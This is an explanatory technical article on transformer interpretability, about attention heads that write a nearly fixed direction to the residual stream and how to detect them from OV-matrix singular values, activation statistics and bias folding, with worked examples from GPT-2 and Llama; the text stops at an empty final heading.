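# Attention heads that write one fixed direction to the residual stream

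## What an attention head adds to the residual stream

A fixed-direction head is an attention head in a transformer language model whose output points in nearly the same direction whatever text the model processes, although the size and sign of that output may vary. If the size hardly varies either, the head works like a learned bias, and a constant vector could replace it. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, so a head that adds the same thing everywhere is unusual. Researchers disagree about how to find such heads, what they do for the model, and whether a whole head is the right thing to look for.

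### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It first looks up a vector for each token in the text. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often use as a test case, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then go through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part with 12 heads, which can carry information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time.

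Each part computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector instead of overwriting it. The running total is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the total into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

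Since everything enters the stream by addition, the stream can be written as a sum with one term for each head and each MLP, and each term's contribution can be studied separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) extends this to the model's final scores, which are also a sum with one term per component, leaving aside a last normalisation step. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. A vector added in layer 2 is still available in layer 11, which is one reason even a constant vector can matter.

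Before a layer reads from the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Llama 2 and other recent models use RMSNorm, a variant without the subtraction. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights, which is possible because those operations are fixed, so in the formulas below x_j stands for the normalised vector at position j.

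### Where a head attends and what it writes

A head's query and key weights determine where it attends. For the token at position i, the head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query vector, and multiplies x_j by a matrix W_K to get a key vector for each position j up to and including i. The score for each position is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights a_ij, which are all positive and sum to 1. A head therefore always attends somewhere, and some heads place most of their weight on an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives high weight regardless of content.

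The value and output weights determine what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues describe the computation in three steps:

1. Multiply each x_j by the value matrix W_V, which gives a value vector of 64 numbers in GPT-2 small.
2. Average the value vectors, using the attention weights a_ij.
3. Multiply the average by the output matrix W_O, which gives a vector of 768 numbers, and add that to the stream at position i.

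All three steps fit in one line:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j

The product W_O W_V is the head's OV matrix. The factors go in the opposite order when vectors are written as rows. The original description of the transformer stacks the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head and adding the heads' outputs gives exactly the same result. Here, W_O means one head's block.

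The vector W_O W_V x_j does not depend on the attending position i, so a source token that receives a given amount of attention contributes the same vector whichever position attends to it. If the attention weights are held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its inputs. For example, a head that gives weight 0.9 to the first token and 0.1 to the word "cat" writes 0.9 times the OV matrix's result for the first token plus 0.1 times its result for "cat".

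Attention weights show where a head attends but not what it writes to the residual stream. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a short set of online notes, describes two ways they can mislead: a head may attend to the obviously relevant token and write something irrelevant, or attend to a token that looks unimportant and write something specific. Checking whether a head's output is constant therefore requires looking at the vectors it adds.

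### The 64-dimension limit

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span. In GPT-2 small the OV matrix is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64, because everything the head moves passes through a value vector of 64 numbers. The head's output is always a combination of the 64 columns of W_O (step 3), so it lies in the same 64-dimensional subspace of the stream for every text.

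The 64-dimension ceiling applies to every head in the model, so it doesn't distinguish fixed-direction heads, which use only about one of those dimensions. The rank of a head's weights doesn't distinguish them either. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that all the attention-head weight matrices in GPT-2 small have rank exactly 64. Rank counts a direction in full even if it is a thousandth as strong as the strongest one. Training almost never leaves a direction with a strength of exactly zero, so a useful measure has to take strength into account.

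### Singular values

The singular value decomposition does this. It rewrites a matrix as a list in which every item has a read direction, a strength and a write direction. For the OV matrix, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, write it as

W_O W_V = Σ_k ω_k o_k v_kᵀ

where k runs from 1 to the head's dimension. The read directions v_k are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the write directions o_k. The strengths ω_k are the singular values; none is negative, and by convention the largest comes first. To apply the matrix to a token's vector x_j, take the dot product of x_j with each v_k, multiply by ω_k, and add that much of o_k.

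Suppose a head has only two items, with strengths 5 and 0.5. A token whose dot products with the two read directions are 2 and 3 gives an output of 10 along the first write direction and 1.5 along the second. A token with dot products −2 and 1 gives −10 and 0.5. Both outputs lie close to the same line but point in nearly opposite directions. But a token with dot products 0.1 and 4 gives 0.5 and 2, which is mostly along the weaker direction. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applies the decomposition to the heads of the image model CLIP, and likewise cautions in a footnote that the effective contribution of a write direction also depends on how well the inputs line up with its read direction, and on the attention scores.

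Real heads are often less lopsided than the made-up one. In Llama 3.2-1B, Cho and colleagues looked at a head in layer 11 whose two largest OV strengths are 0.76 and 0.63, which are too close together for either direction to dominate the matrix. An automatic labelling method described the first read direction as references to Christmas and the second as pumpkin spice and Halloween. Cho and colleagues point out that such methods also produce plausible descriptions of random directions, so the labels may be unreliable, but the strengths don't depend on them.

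### Effective rank

Effective rank condenses the list of strengths into one number, roughly the number of directions that carry nearly all of the matrix's strength. The most common version comes from a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli. Divide each singular value σ_k by the sum of all of them to get shares p_k that add up to 1, compute the entropy of the shares, and take the exponential:

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

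With 64 equal singular values, the result is 64. As one value comes to dominate the others, the result falls towards 1 and the matrix becomes approximately rank one, as *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) explains.

A second version, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest. *ER-LoRA* (2025), a paper on adapting vision models, describes both versions and notes that the stable rank is never the larger of the two. They can differ widely because squaring gives large singular values far more weight. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 63 values of 1 has an entropy-based effective rank of about 53, which suggests that it uses most of its capacity, but a stable rank of about 1.6, which suggests that only one direction matters. A claim that a head has "low effective rank" therefore means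 little unless the formula is specified.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses the entropy version for GPT-2 small. The average over heads is fairly close to 64 for each type of weight matrix, but some heads fall noticeably below it, especially in W_O. This version is not very sensitive to a single large value, so a noticeable drop indicates quite uneven strengths.

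Unevenness in W_O alone is harder to interpret. Doubling one column of W_O and halving the matching row of W_V changes the singular values of W_O, but leaves the OV matrix and the model's behavior unchanged. The effective rank of W_O therefore partly reflects how training happened to divide the scaling between the two matrices, while the effective rank of the OV matrix does not depend on that division.

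One can also compute effective rank from activations instead of weights. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) computes it for a matrix in which each row is one token's activation vector. This measures how many directions the model's activations occupied on a particular body of text, whereas the effective rank of a weight matrix is computed without any text.

### Features and sparsity

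Directions in the residual stream can carry meaning. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in its activations, such as the text being in French or the current word being a plural noun. A later layer can detect the feature by taking a dot product with that direction. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) cites considerable evidence that many concepts are represented as single directions or as subspaces of a few dimensions. It also reports that the features a head uses tend to line up with the singular vectors of its query-key product W_Qᵀ W_K. This result bears more directly on where a head attends than on what it writes.

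Sparsity and low rank are different properties. A vector or matrix is sparse if most of its entries are zero or negligible. The identity matrix of size 768 is extremely sparse, with one non-zero entry per row, but it has full rank. Multiplying a column vector by a row vector, neither containing any zeros, gives a rank-one matrix with no zeros.

Unlike rank, sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, a rotation can turn (1, 0, 0, 0), which has one non-zero entry, into (½, ½, ½, ½), which has four. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The architecture therefore gives the 768 raw coordinates no special status. (This is not true of the neurons inside an MLP, because a non-linear function acts on each of them separately.) So if a head's write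 direction is sparse in the raw coordinates, the explanation must come from training or from some other part of the model.

Singular vectors can also be described in a more meaningful basis than their raw coordinates. Gentile and colleagues express each singular vector of a CLIP head as a combination of a few text concepts from a large pool, so the description is sparse over concepts whether or not the raw coordinates are sparse. For a head in layer 23, their method describes the strongest singular vector with five concepts, including "pink red" with a coefficient of 0.31, "red telephone" with 0.16 and "scarlet reds" with 0.15.

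### Ordinary biases

A bias vector is a list of learned numbers that a layer adds to its output whatever the input is. GPT-2's attention layers have a bias b_V on each head's value vectors and a bias b_O on the output of the layer as a whole. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, write these terms out in full and, as a matter of bookkeeping, give each of the H heads in a layer an equal share of b_O. In the notation used here, the output becomes

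output_i = Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j + W_O b_V + b_O / H

The term W_O b_V does not depend on the attention weights, because they sum to 1 and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Each head in GPT-2 small therefore adds a constant vector, small or large, to the residual stream, whether or not the rest of its output is constant. Llama, PaLM and OLMo leave biases out of their attention matrices, as Ferrando and colleagues note, so any constant part of a head's output in these models must come from the sum over tokens.

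A bias-like head is puzzling because a plain bias could add a constant vector with far fewer parameters and less computation. A bias vector for the residual stream of GPT-2 small takes 768 numbers. A head has four weight matrices of 768 by 64, or 196,608 numbers, and the model has to compute its attention weights afresh for every text. If the head's output appears constant, either the head provides something that a plain bias would not, or its output varies in some way that the measurement missed. The answer also affects how people interpret the model, because somebody who sees a strong attention pattern is likely to look for information that the head carries from one token to the other, and a constant vector carries none.

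A head that writes one fixed direction may still affect later components. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) switched off parts of GPT-2 small to see which ones a task needed. Setting a component's output to zero gave noisy results, and they suspected that later components might rely on its average output as "an implicit bias term".

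## When a head's output keeps one direction

With M as shorthand for the OV matrix W_O W_V, and leaving biases aside for now, an attention head's output at position i is

output_i = Σ_j a_ij M x_j

A head's output normally changes direction from text to text because the attention weights a_ij and the token vectors x_j change. It stays close to one line if the OV matrix M can write only along that line, if the head always attends to a token whose vector never changes, or if the value vectors have a large part in common. These conditions can occur together. The first fixes only the output's direction, while the other two can also fix its size.

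### An OV matrix of nearly rank one

Suppose the singular value decomposition of M has only one item, with strength s, write direction u and read direction v, so that M = s u vᵀ. For a token with vector x_j, the matrix gives s (v · x_j) u, which is a number times u. Averaging over the tokens gives another number times u:

output_i = z_i u, where z_i = s Σ_j a_ij (v · x_j)

The text and the attention weights affect z_i but not u. The output keeps one direction if either factor of M, W_O or W_V, has rank one. If W_O can write only along u, the output lies along u however many directions W_V reads. If W_V turns every token into a multiple of the same value vector, W_O maps them all to multiples of one output vector. The matrices of real heads also have weaker directions, so the formula is approximate for them and fails on inputs that have only a small component along v.

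A small example in three dimensions shows what varies. Let M = 4 u vᵀ with u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0), and let the text have two tokens with vectors (1, 2, 0) and (−0.5, 1, 3). The read direction v picks out the first coordinate and ignores the other two, so M gives 4u for the first token and −2u for the second. The output then depends on how the head divides its attention:

| Attention to first and second token | Size along u | Output vector |
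|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | (1.5, 2, 0) |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | (−0.3, −0.4, 0) |
| 1 and 0 | 4 | (2.4, 3.2, 0) |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 3.6 − 0.2 = 3.4 | (2.04, 2.72, 0) |

With attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the head writes 2.5u. With the weights swapped, it writes −0.5u, which is on the same line but a fifth as long and in the opposite direction. This fixed-direction head differs from a learned bias because no constant vector can match both outputs. The best constant for these two cases is their average, 1u, which is off by 1.5u each time.

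The number z can also carry information. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train replacement attention layers in which every head has a rank-one OV matrix. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, each replacement layer has about 6,000 heads instead of the original 12, and only the 64 with the largest z write anything at each token. One head always writes along a direction that raises the probability of "you". Its z is large when the current word came just before "you" earlier in the text, for example at a second "thank" after an earlier "thank you". If z were constant, the head would raise the probability of "you" everywhere. He, Wang and colleagues scale each write direction to length 1 and move its original length into the value weights, so that z alone gives the size of the output.

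### Attention to one unchanging token

Now let M have any rank, and suppose the head gives all of its attention to the first token from every position. The sum then has one term, so the output is M x_1. If x_1 is the same in every text, so is the output, including its size and sign. In the example, this is the row with attention 1 and 0, where the head always writes 4u.

The first token is a good candidate because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it attends to itself with a weight of exactly 1, as *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to the first token, which cannot attend to any of them. Many models also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of every text. Its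 vector enters the model the same in every text, and each layer changes it in the same way, so at any given layer it is identical across texts. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* uses random tokens to measure how much vectors vary at each position, because a BOS token would make the variance at the first position exactly zero.

Without a BOS token, the first word differs from text to text, but normalisation can remove most of the difference. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens. A massive activation is a coordinate of the residual stream that is far larger in magnitude than the rest, and it occurs only at a few tokens, such as the first. In Llama 2 7B, where each vector has 4,096 coordinates, the two largest average about 2,557 and −1,507, while a typical coordinate is around 0.2. RMSNorm divides the vector by its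 root mean square, which those two coordinates alone bring to about 46. After the division they are about 55 and −32, and a typical coordinate is about 0.004, so almost nothing specific to the word remains. If both large coordinates grow or shrink by the same factor, the division cancels that change too.

In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or newline also has massive activations, and Sun and colleagues found that its normalised vector is extremely similar to the first token's. A head can therefore shift attention from one of these tokens to the other and still write almost the same thing, as long as the total attention on the two stays the same.

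Heads that read strongly from the attention sink don't write a consistent direction in every model. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly they read from the sink. In Llama and Mistral, which start with a BOS token, the top tenth of heads write in much more consistent directions across prompts than the bottom tenth. In Qwen, the first token changes with the prompt, and the output of the top heads changes with it. For two heads in Qwen's layer 5, the identity of the first token accounts for 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the output. The output of these heads carries the identity of the first token to later layers, and attention patterns alone would not distinguish them from heads that write a constant.

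A head also rarely puts all of its attention on the sink. Sun and colleagues split the attention output into two parts, one from the few tokens that receive most of the attention and one from all the others. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a study of multimodal models, uses the same split and describes the sink's contribution as a bias term shared by all token outputs. This description is exact only if every position attends to the sink equally.

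In the example, a leak of 10% of the attention to the second token reduces the output by 15%, from 4u to 3.4u, because the first token contributes 0.4u less and the second subtracts another 0.2u. The output keeps its direction only because M has rank one. If M were the identity matrix, which has full rank, full attention to the first token would give (1, 2, 0). The same leak would give (0.85, 1.9, 0.3), which is a little shorter and points about 9 degrees away.

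Attention that leaks to other tokens matters more when the constant is small. In the models that *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examines, the sink's value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value vector in the same head. If the sink's value vector is 10 times shorter and W_O stretches all value vectors about equally, a head with 90% of its attention on the sink writes a constant of length 0.09, where 1 is what a typical token would contribute at full attention. The other tokens can contribute up to 0.10. So a head can put nearly all its attention on one token while about half of what it writes comes from other tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink's value vector as zero, which leaves no constant, and the idea that these heads are switched off starts from that assumption.

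### A part that all value vectors share

A head can also write something constant while its attention moves freely from token to token. Split each token's contribution into M x_j = c + d_j, where c is the same for every token and d_j is specific to token j. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the average of c is c:

output_i = c + Σ_j a_ij d_j

If c is long compared with the weighted average of the d_j, the output stays close to c in direction and length. Broad attention makes this more likely, because the d_j then partly cancel. If the d_j are unrelated and the head attends equally to 100 tokens, their average is about a tenth as long as a typical d_j.

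The value bias b_V is the simplest shared part, and it adds W_O b_V to c. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, compare it with the other biases in an attention layer. A key bias has no effect, because it adds the same number to all the scores of a given query, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. They checked this by overwriting the biases of trained RoBERTa-large classifiers with random numbers between −5 and 5. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy stayed at 96.4% with random key biases and fell to 49.1%, about chance, with random value biases. The result agrees with the algebra, but it is weaker evidence of how much the trained value biases contribute, since random numbers of that size may simply drown out the rest of the value vector.

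Layer normalisation supplies a second shared part. The blog post *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* points out that each layer norm in GPT-2 small has a learned shift, β. This shift is added to every token's vector. Together with the value bias b_V, it contributes W_O (W_V β + b_V) to the head's output. Llama 2 has neither term, so in that model c can only come from what the normalised token vectors have in common, such as a non-zero average.

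All of this holds only if nothing rescales the average afterwards. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a newer design that multiplies the attention output by an input-dependent gate, so that a head can write nothing. If the gate is a single number g_i for the whole head, the shared part becomes g_i c. Its direction is still fixed, but its size changes with the input, so it is no longer a bias.

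### Measuring direction and size separately

To test for a fixed direction, run the model on many texts and collect the head's output vectors o_1, …, o_N. For any unit vector w, (w · o_n)² is the part of the squared length of o_n that lies along w. Choose the w that captures the most, and divide by the total:

direction share = max over w of Σ_n (w · o_n)² / Σ_n |o_n|²

The direction share is 1 if all outputs lie on one line, and about 1/64 if they spread evenly over the 64 dimensions available to a head in GPT-2 small. It is also the reciprocal of the stable rank of the matrix whose rows are the outputs. Principal component analysis is a similar calculation, but it normally starts by subtracting the average output. That would be a mistake here because every output of a perfect learned bias equals the average, so the subtraction would leave only zeros.

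To test whether the size is constant as well, take the best w and compute z_n = w · o_n for each output. Then compare how much these numbers vary with how large they are on average:

relative spread = standard deviation of z_n / |mean of z_n|

A fixed-direction head has a direction share near 1, whatever its relative spread. A learned bias has both a direction share near 1 and a relative spread near 0. If the output often changes sign, the mean is close to zero and the relative spread is very large, as it should be, because no constant could replace such a head.

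In the example, every output lies along u, so the direction share is always 1 and only the relative spread differs. If the head writes 2.5u half of the time and −0.5u the other half, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the relative spread is 1.5. If it writes 4u half of the time and 3.4u the other half, the mean is 3.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the relative spread is about 0.08. When the direction share is 1, a constant equal to the average output accounts for 1 / (1 + spread²) of the total squared output, which is 31% in the first case and over 99% in the second.

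Cosine similarity, a common way to compare outputs, doesn't separate the line that a head's outputs lie on from the signed amount the head writes along it. The cosine between 2.5u and −0.5u is −1, the value for opposite directions, although both outputs lie on the same line. The cosine between 4u and 0.1u is 1, the same as for two identical outputs, even though the first is 40 times as large.

Neither measure has a natural cut-off, and both depend on the texts used to compute them. A head's output direction may look constant on news articles but vary on computer code. High scores can also be misleading, especially when a few very long output vectors dominate the sums.

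### Folding a constant into an explicit bias

If part of a head's output is truly constant, it can go into b_O, the bias on the output of the attention layer, without any change in what the model computes. For value biases this is routine. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of a software library for studying transformers, sets every b_V to zero and adds the missing terms to the layer's bias:

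new b_O = b_O + Σ_h W_O b_V, where the sum runs over the heads h in the layer

According to the documentation, the constant makes a head's effect harder to interpret, and it doesn't matter which head a bias belongs to, because the layer adds up the outputs of all its heads. A layer therefore needs only one bias vector, however many constants its heads supply.

The constant from an unchanging first token can move to b_O as well. The attention to the first token is 1 minus the attention to all the others, which allows one to rewrite the output as

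output_i = M x_1 + Σ_{j>1} a_ij (M x_j − M x_1)

The term M x_1 is no longer multiplied by an attention weight, so if x_1 is the same in every text, M x_1 can be moved into b_O exactly. The head then only has to write the correction. In the example, the bias supplies 4u, and the correction is −6u times the attention to the second token. With a leak of 10%, the correction is −0.6u and the total is 3.4u, as before.

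Removing the head without keeping the correction changes the model unless the correction is zero. The constant vector with the smallest average squared error is the head's average output. If the head writes 4u and 3.4u equally often, the best constant is 3.7u, which is off by 0.3u every time.

The rewriting is also valid with any other fixed vector r in place of x_1, so one can give any head a "constant part" M r by picking an r and including the difference in the correction. A constant is a useful description of a head only when the correction is small, which depends on the head's outputs on real text.

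Sun and colleagues built both sorts of constant into small GPT-2 models before training. One version adds a learned vector v′ to each head's attention output, as an ordinary bias with the same size at every position. The other gives each head a learned key k′ and value v′, which act like an extra token that is always available. This adds v′ multiplied by the attention the extra token receives, so the direction is fixed but the size can change from one position to the next. Massive activations disappeared in the models with the extra key and value, but not in those with the plain added vector. This suggests that a constant alone does not replace what these models get from attending to a fixed token, and that being able to vary the amount also matters.

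## The view that the weights reveal these heads

A model's weights stay the same whatever text it processes, so a property that follows from a head's weights alone holds for every text, including texts nobody has tried. The direction share and relative spread, by contrast, can change with the choice of texts. That choice doesn't matter if an OV matrix can write only along one line. The search also takes little compute, since GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and each one needs only a small calculation.

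*Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* avoids data, even though it is easier to watch what part of a network does on particular inputs. Any structure found that way may come from the training texts instead of the model, and it may disappear on unusual inputs.

Some evidence suggests that the output weights shape what attention layers write. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* that about 60% of the directions account for 99% of the variance in attention outputs. The pattern held across several model families and datasets, and they attribute it to the output projection matrix. But in a 768-dimensional residual stream, 60% is about 460 directions, and the result concerns attention outputs in general, so it doesn't single out any head.

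### Finding the strongest write direction

The first step is to form each head's OV matrix M from its value matrix W_V and its block of the layer's output weights, as the online tutorial *Rethinking Value and Output Matrices in Multi-Head Attention* (2025) does. Folding the layer norm's learned scale into W_V beforehand helps, because otherwise a coordinate that the layer norm magnifies looks less important to the head than it is.

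Since M has rank at most 64, there is no need to decompose the full 768 by 768 matrix. Write W_O = Q_O R_O and W_Vᵀ = Q_V R_V, where the columns of Q_O and Q_V are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and R_O and R_V are 64 by 64. Then

M = Q_O (R_O R_Vᵀ) Q_Vᵀ

The non-zero singular values of M are those of the small matrix in brackets. Multiplying that matrix's left singular vectors by Q_O gives the head's write directions.

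The next step is to plot the singular values and look for one that stands far above the rest. A simple measure is the top direction's share of the squared strength:

strength share = σ_1² / Σ_k σ_k²

This is the reciprocal of the stable rank of M. If the token vectors were independent and spread evenly around zero in all directions, it would equal the direction share of the head's outputs. Real token vectors are not spread like that, which is the main objection to the procedure.

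The top value has to be very large before one direction dominates. Suppose the other 63 values are all 1. A top value of 5 would stand out on a plot, but its strength share is only 25/88, or 28%. The top value would have to be about 24 for its share to reach 90%.

In GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers, the singular values of the OV matrices fall roughly exponentially down to the 64th, with a steeper drop over the first few, and the curves are similar from head to head. As a rough illustration, if 64 values fell from 10 to 0.6 by the same ratio at each step, the top one would have a strength share of about 9%. Most heads in such a model have no single dominant write direction, so a head that did have one would be easy to spot.

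Even random weights give unequal singular values, so it helps to know how unequal chance would make them. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* compares heads in GPT-2 with a random-matrix baseline. Head 6 in layer 7 stays close to the baseline. Head 0 in layer 1 has values well above it, a sign that training strengthened particular directions. The paper compares query-key matrices, but the same method works for OV matrices. A 768 by 64 matrix of independent random numbers with variance 1 has singular values between about √768 − √64 = 19.7 and √768 + √64 = 35.7. In the product of two such matrices, the largest value is therefore at most about (35.7 / 19.7)² = 3.3 times the smallest non-zero one, so chance can't plausibly explain a head whose top value is ten times its second.

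### Working out what the direction does

Once a head has a clear top write direction u, one can check how many residual coordinates it uses. For a unit vector, a convenient count is

number of coordinates = 1 / Σ_c u_c⁴

This gives 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0) and 4 for (½, ½, ½, ½). A random direction in 768 dimensions scores about 257 instead of 768, because its entries vary in size. A write direction that scores 5 is therefore too sparse to have arisen by chance.

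One way to name the direction is to multiply u by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. This gives one number per token. When the head writes a positive amount along u, the scores of tokens with large positive numbers rise and the scores of tokens with large negative numbers fall. The sign of u is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both u and its read direction leaves M unchanged. When the model runs, the text determines whether the head writes a positive or negative amount along u.

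In layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, this method gives recognisable topics. Head 10 has separate write directions for writing, recordings, journals and social media. Applying the same method to random matrices gives no such groups. One can also edit the weights by subtracting a single term σ_k u_k v_kᵀ from an OV matrix. Head 3 in the same layer has one direction associated with fire and another with ice. After a prompt that calls for "fire", subtracting the fire term lowers the probability of that word more than subtracting other terms does, while subtracting the ice term raises it. The edits rarely change the model's overall behaviour, probably because other layers have similar functions.

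In many of these heads, the strongest direction has very common tokens at one end and very rare ones at the other, with no particular topic. This direction is the most interesting one for finding bias-like heads, because a head that always wrote the same amount along it would make common words more likely everywhere, or less likely, as an ordinary bias could. The weights alone don't show that any head does this, because the amount depends on the head's input.

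The token lists are much less useful in early layers. Before about layer 5 of GPT-2 medium, most of them have no common theme. An early head's output passes through many later components before it reaches the unembedding, so it makes more sense to look for the components that read it. For a later component that reads the stream through a matrix B, one can compute

reading strength = |B u| / ‖B‖

where ‖B‖ is the square root of the sum of B's squared singular values. B can be the input weights of an MLP, the OV matrix of a later head, or its query-key product W_Qᵀ W_K, transposed if the direction enters through the query. Elhage and colleagues use a similar composition score for two heads, ‖B M‖ / (‖B‖ ‖M‖). If M has only one item, s u vᵀ, then s and v cancel and their score becomes the reading strength of u. A random direction in GPT-2 small would score about 1/√768, or 0.036.

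A head that acts as a learned bias adds the same vector at every position, so it shifts all the keys of a later head equally. Like a key bias, this shift has no effect on attention. Apart from effects through normalisation, such a head can influence later components only through queries, values and MLPs, so a high reading strength on the key side would be misleading.

### What the first layer of GPT-2 small shows

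*Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* is a thorough attempt to work out from the weights where attention heads attend. It doesn't decompose the output matrix of any of the 12 heads, so it isn't evidence that any of them has a low-rank or sparse output matrix. It does show how much can be learned from weights alone when looking for a head that always attends to the same place, and which residual coordinates have a meaning of their own.

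The first layer is the easiest place to try this because no information has passed between tokens yet. The vector at each position depends only on the token and its position. The author splits both the query and the key into four parts, from the token, the position, the layer norm's shift and the attention bias. This gives 16 terms in each attention score. Eight of them are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them, and the author examines the rest. The result is a grouping of the heads:

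| Heads | What they look for |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6, 7 | The rest of an incomplete word or name |
| 1, 5, 10 | Earlier copies of the current token, or very similar tokens |
| 0, 2, 8, perhaps 11 | Words that clarify the context |
| 9 | Related words that are not too similar, perhaps to find the scope of the text |

The most important head here is head 5, which attends only to tokens very like the current one, so the vector it reads changes with the current word. Its token terms vary so much more than its position terms that position only determines which copy gets the most attention. The position terms favour the first position, whereas in most of the heads they favour recent tokens. A reader who looked only at these terms would wrongly conclude that head 5 always attends to the first token and writes something close to a constant.

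The post also finds that the first position's embedding has much larger entries than those of other positions. Layer normalisation scales the sum of the token and position embeddings to a standard size, so the token embedding makes up a smaller share of the vector at the first position than elsewhere. One can infer from the weights alone that what a head reads there varies less from word to word, which would make its output more constant if it attended to the first token.

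The position embedding is also sparse, with most of it in about 60 of the 768 raw coordinates. The 50 or so most important of these hardly overlap with the main directions of the token embedding. The author guesses that this comes from dropout, which sets a random 10% of coordinates to zero during training and so treats each coordinate separately. A head whose write direction lies mainly in those coordinates could plausibly be changing the model's position information, and one could see that from its weights.

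The author tested the embedding result on the running model. Deleting the position embedding from all but the 60 most positional coordinates left the model's loss, its average prediction error, almost unchanged. Deleting the token embedding from the 30 or so most positional coordinates slightly lowered the loss. This is apparently because GPT-2 has to use the same matrix for token embedding and unembedding, and the edit changed only the token embedding.

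The descriptions of the heads have weaker support, because they come from sorting large tables of scores and looking at the results, without switching off any head. The author compared approximate and exact scores in one example and found the approximation consistently 0.5 to 1 too low, because it treats the division in the layer norm as fixed. An equal error in every score doesn't affect attention, so the comparisons between tokens may well still hold. But an output's size depends directly on that division, so this reasoning would not apply to a claim that a head writes a constant amount.

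### Narrow channels between heads

One head can influence another through only a few dimensions. *Talking Heads* (2024), a study of how two language models suppress particular items from their context, reports that the models write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, where later layers read them. Decomposing the heads' weight matrices into singular directions helped locate these subspaces. In GPT-2, one of them has three dimensions, and shifting activations within it changes which item in a list the model selects. When the list has too many items, the subspace becomes crowded and the model has trouble copying the right one.

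This supports looking for a head's function in a few strong directions. But a head that writes in only a few directions doesn't necessarily write the same thing every time. The three-dimensional channel is useful because what the heads write there changes with an item's position in the list.

A head may also have one important direction among several. Ahmad and colleagues put a learned mask over the singular directions inside each head. Applied to the OV matrix, this amounts to

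masked matrix = Σ_k m_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

where m_k = 1 keeps an item and m_k = 0 removes it. They conclude that a single head can carry out several independent computations, and that one can strengthen or suppress these separately by intervening on individual directions. A head with a modest strength share might therefore still contain one direction that works like a bias, alongside others that don't. Choosing the masks requires running the model on a task, so this is no longer a method that uses weights alone.

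Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* goes further and splits a language model's weights into simple subcomponents. The method is based on the idea that neurons, heads and whole layers don't always correspond to individual, interpretable computations. If that is right, a search over whole heads could miss fixed directions written by only part of a head.

The evidence that singular vectors are meaningful is best developed for query-key matrices. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) rewrites the inputs to each attention head in GPT-2 small in terms of the singular vectors of that head's query-key matrix. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. In the new coordinates, a few terms make up most of an attention score, which helps identify the earlier heads that contributed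 to it. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* later tested the underlying assumption directly by looking for a high cosine similarity between a feature and a singular vector of the query-key matrix.

These results help find the later heads that read a write direction, since a head's strongest query directions are good candidates for what it reads from the stream. They don't establish that a head writes along the singular vectors of its OV matrix, because training could organise the OV matrix differently from the QK matrix.

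### Models trained to have sparse weights

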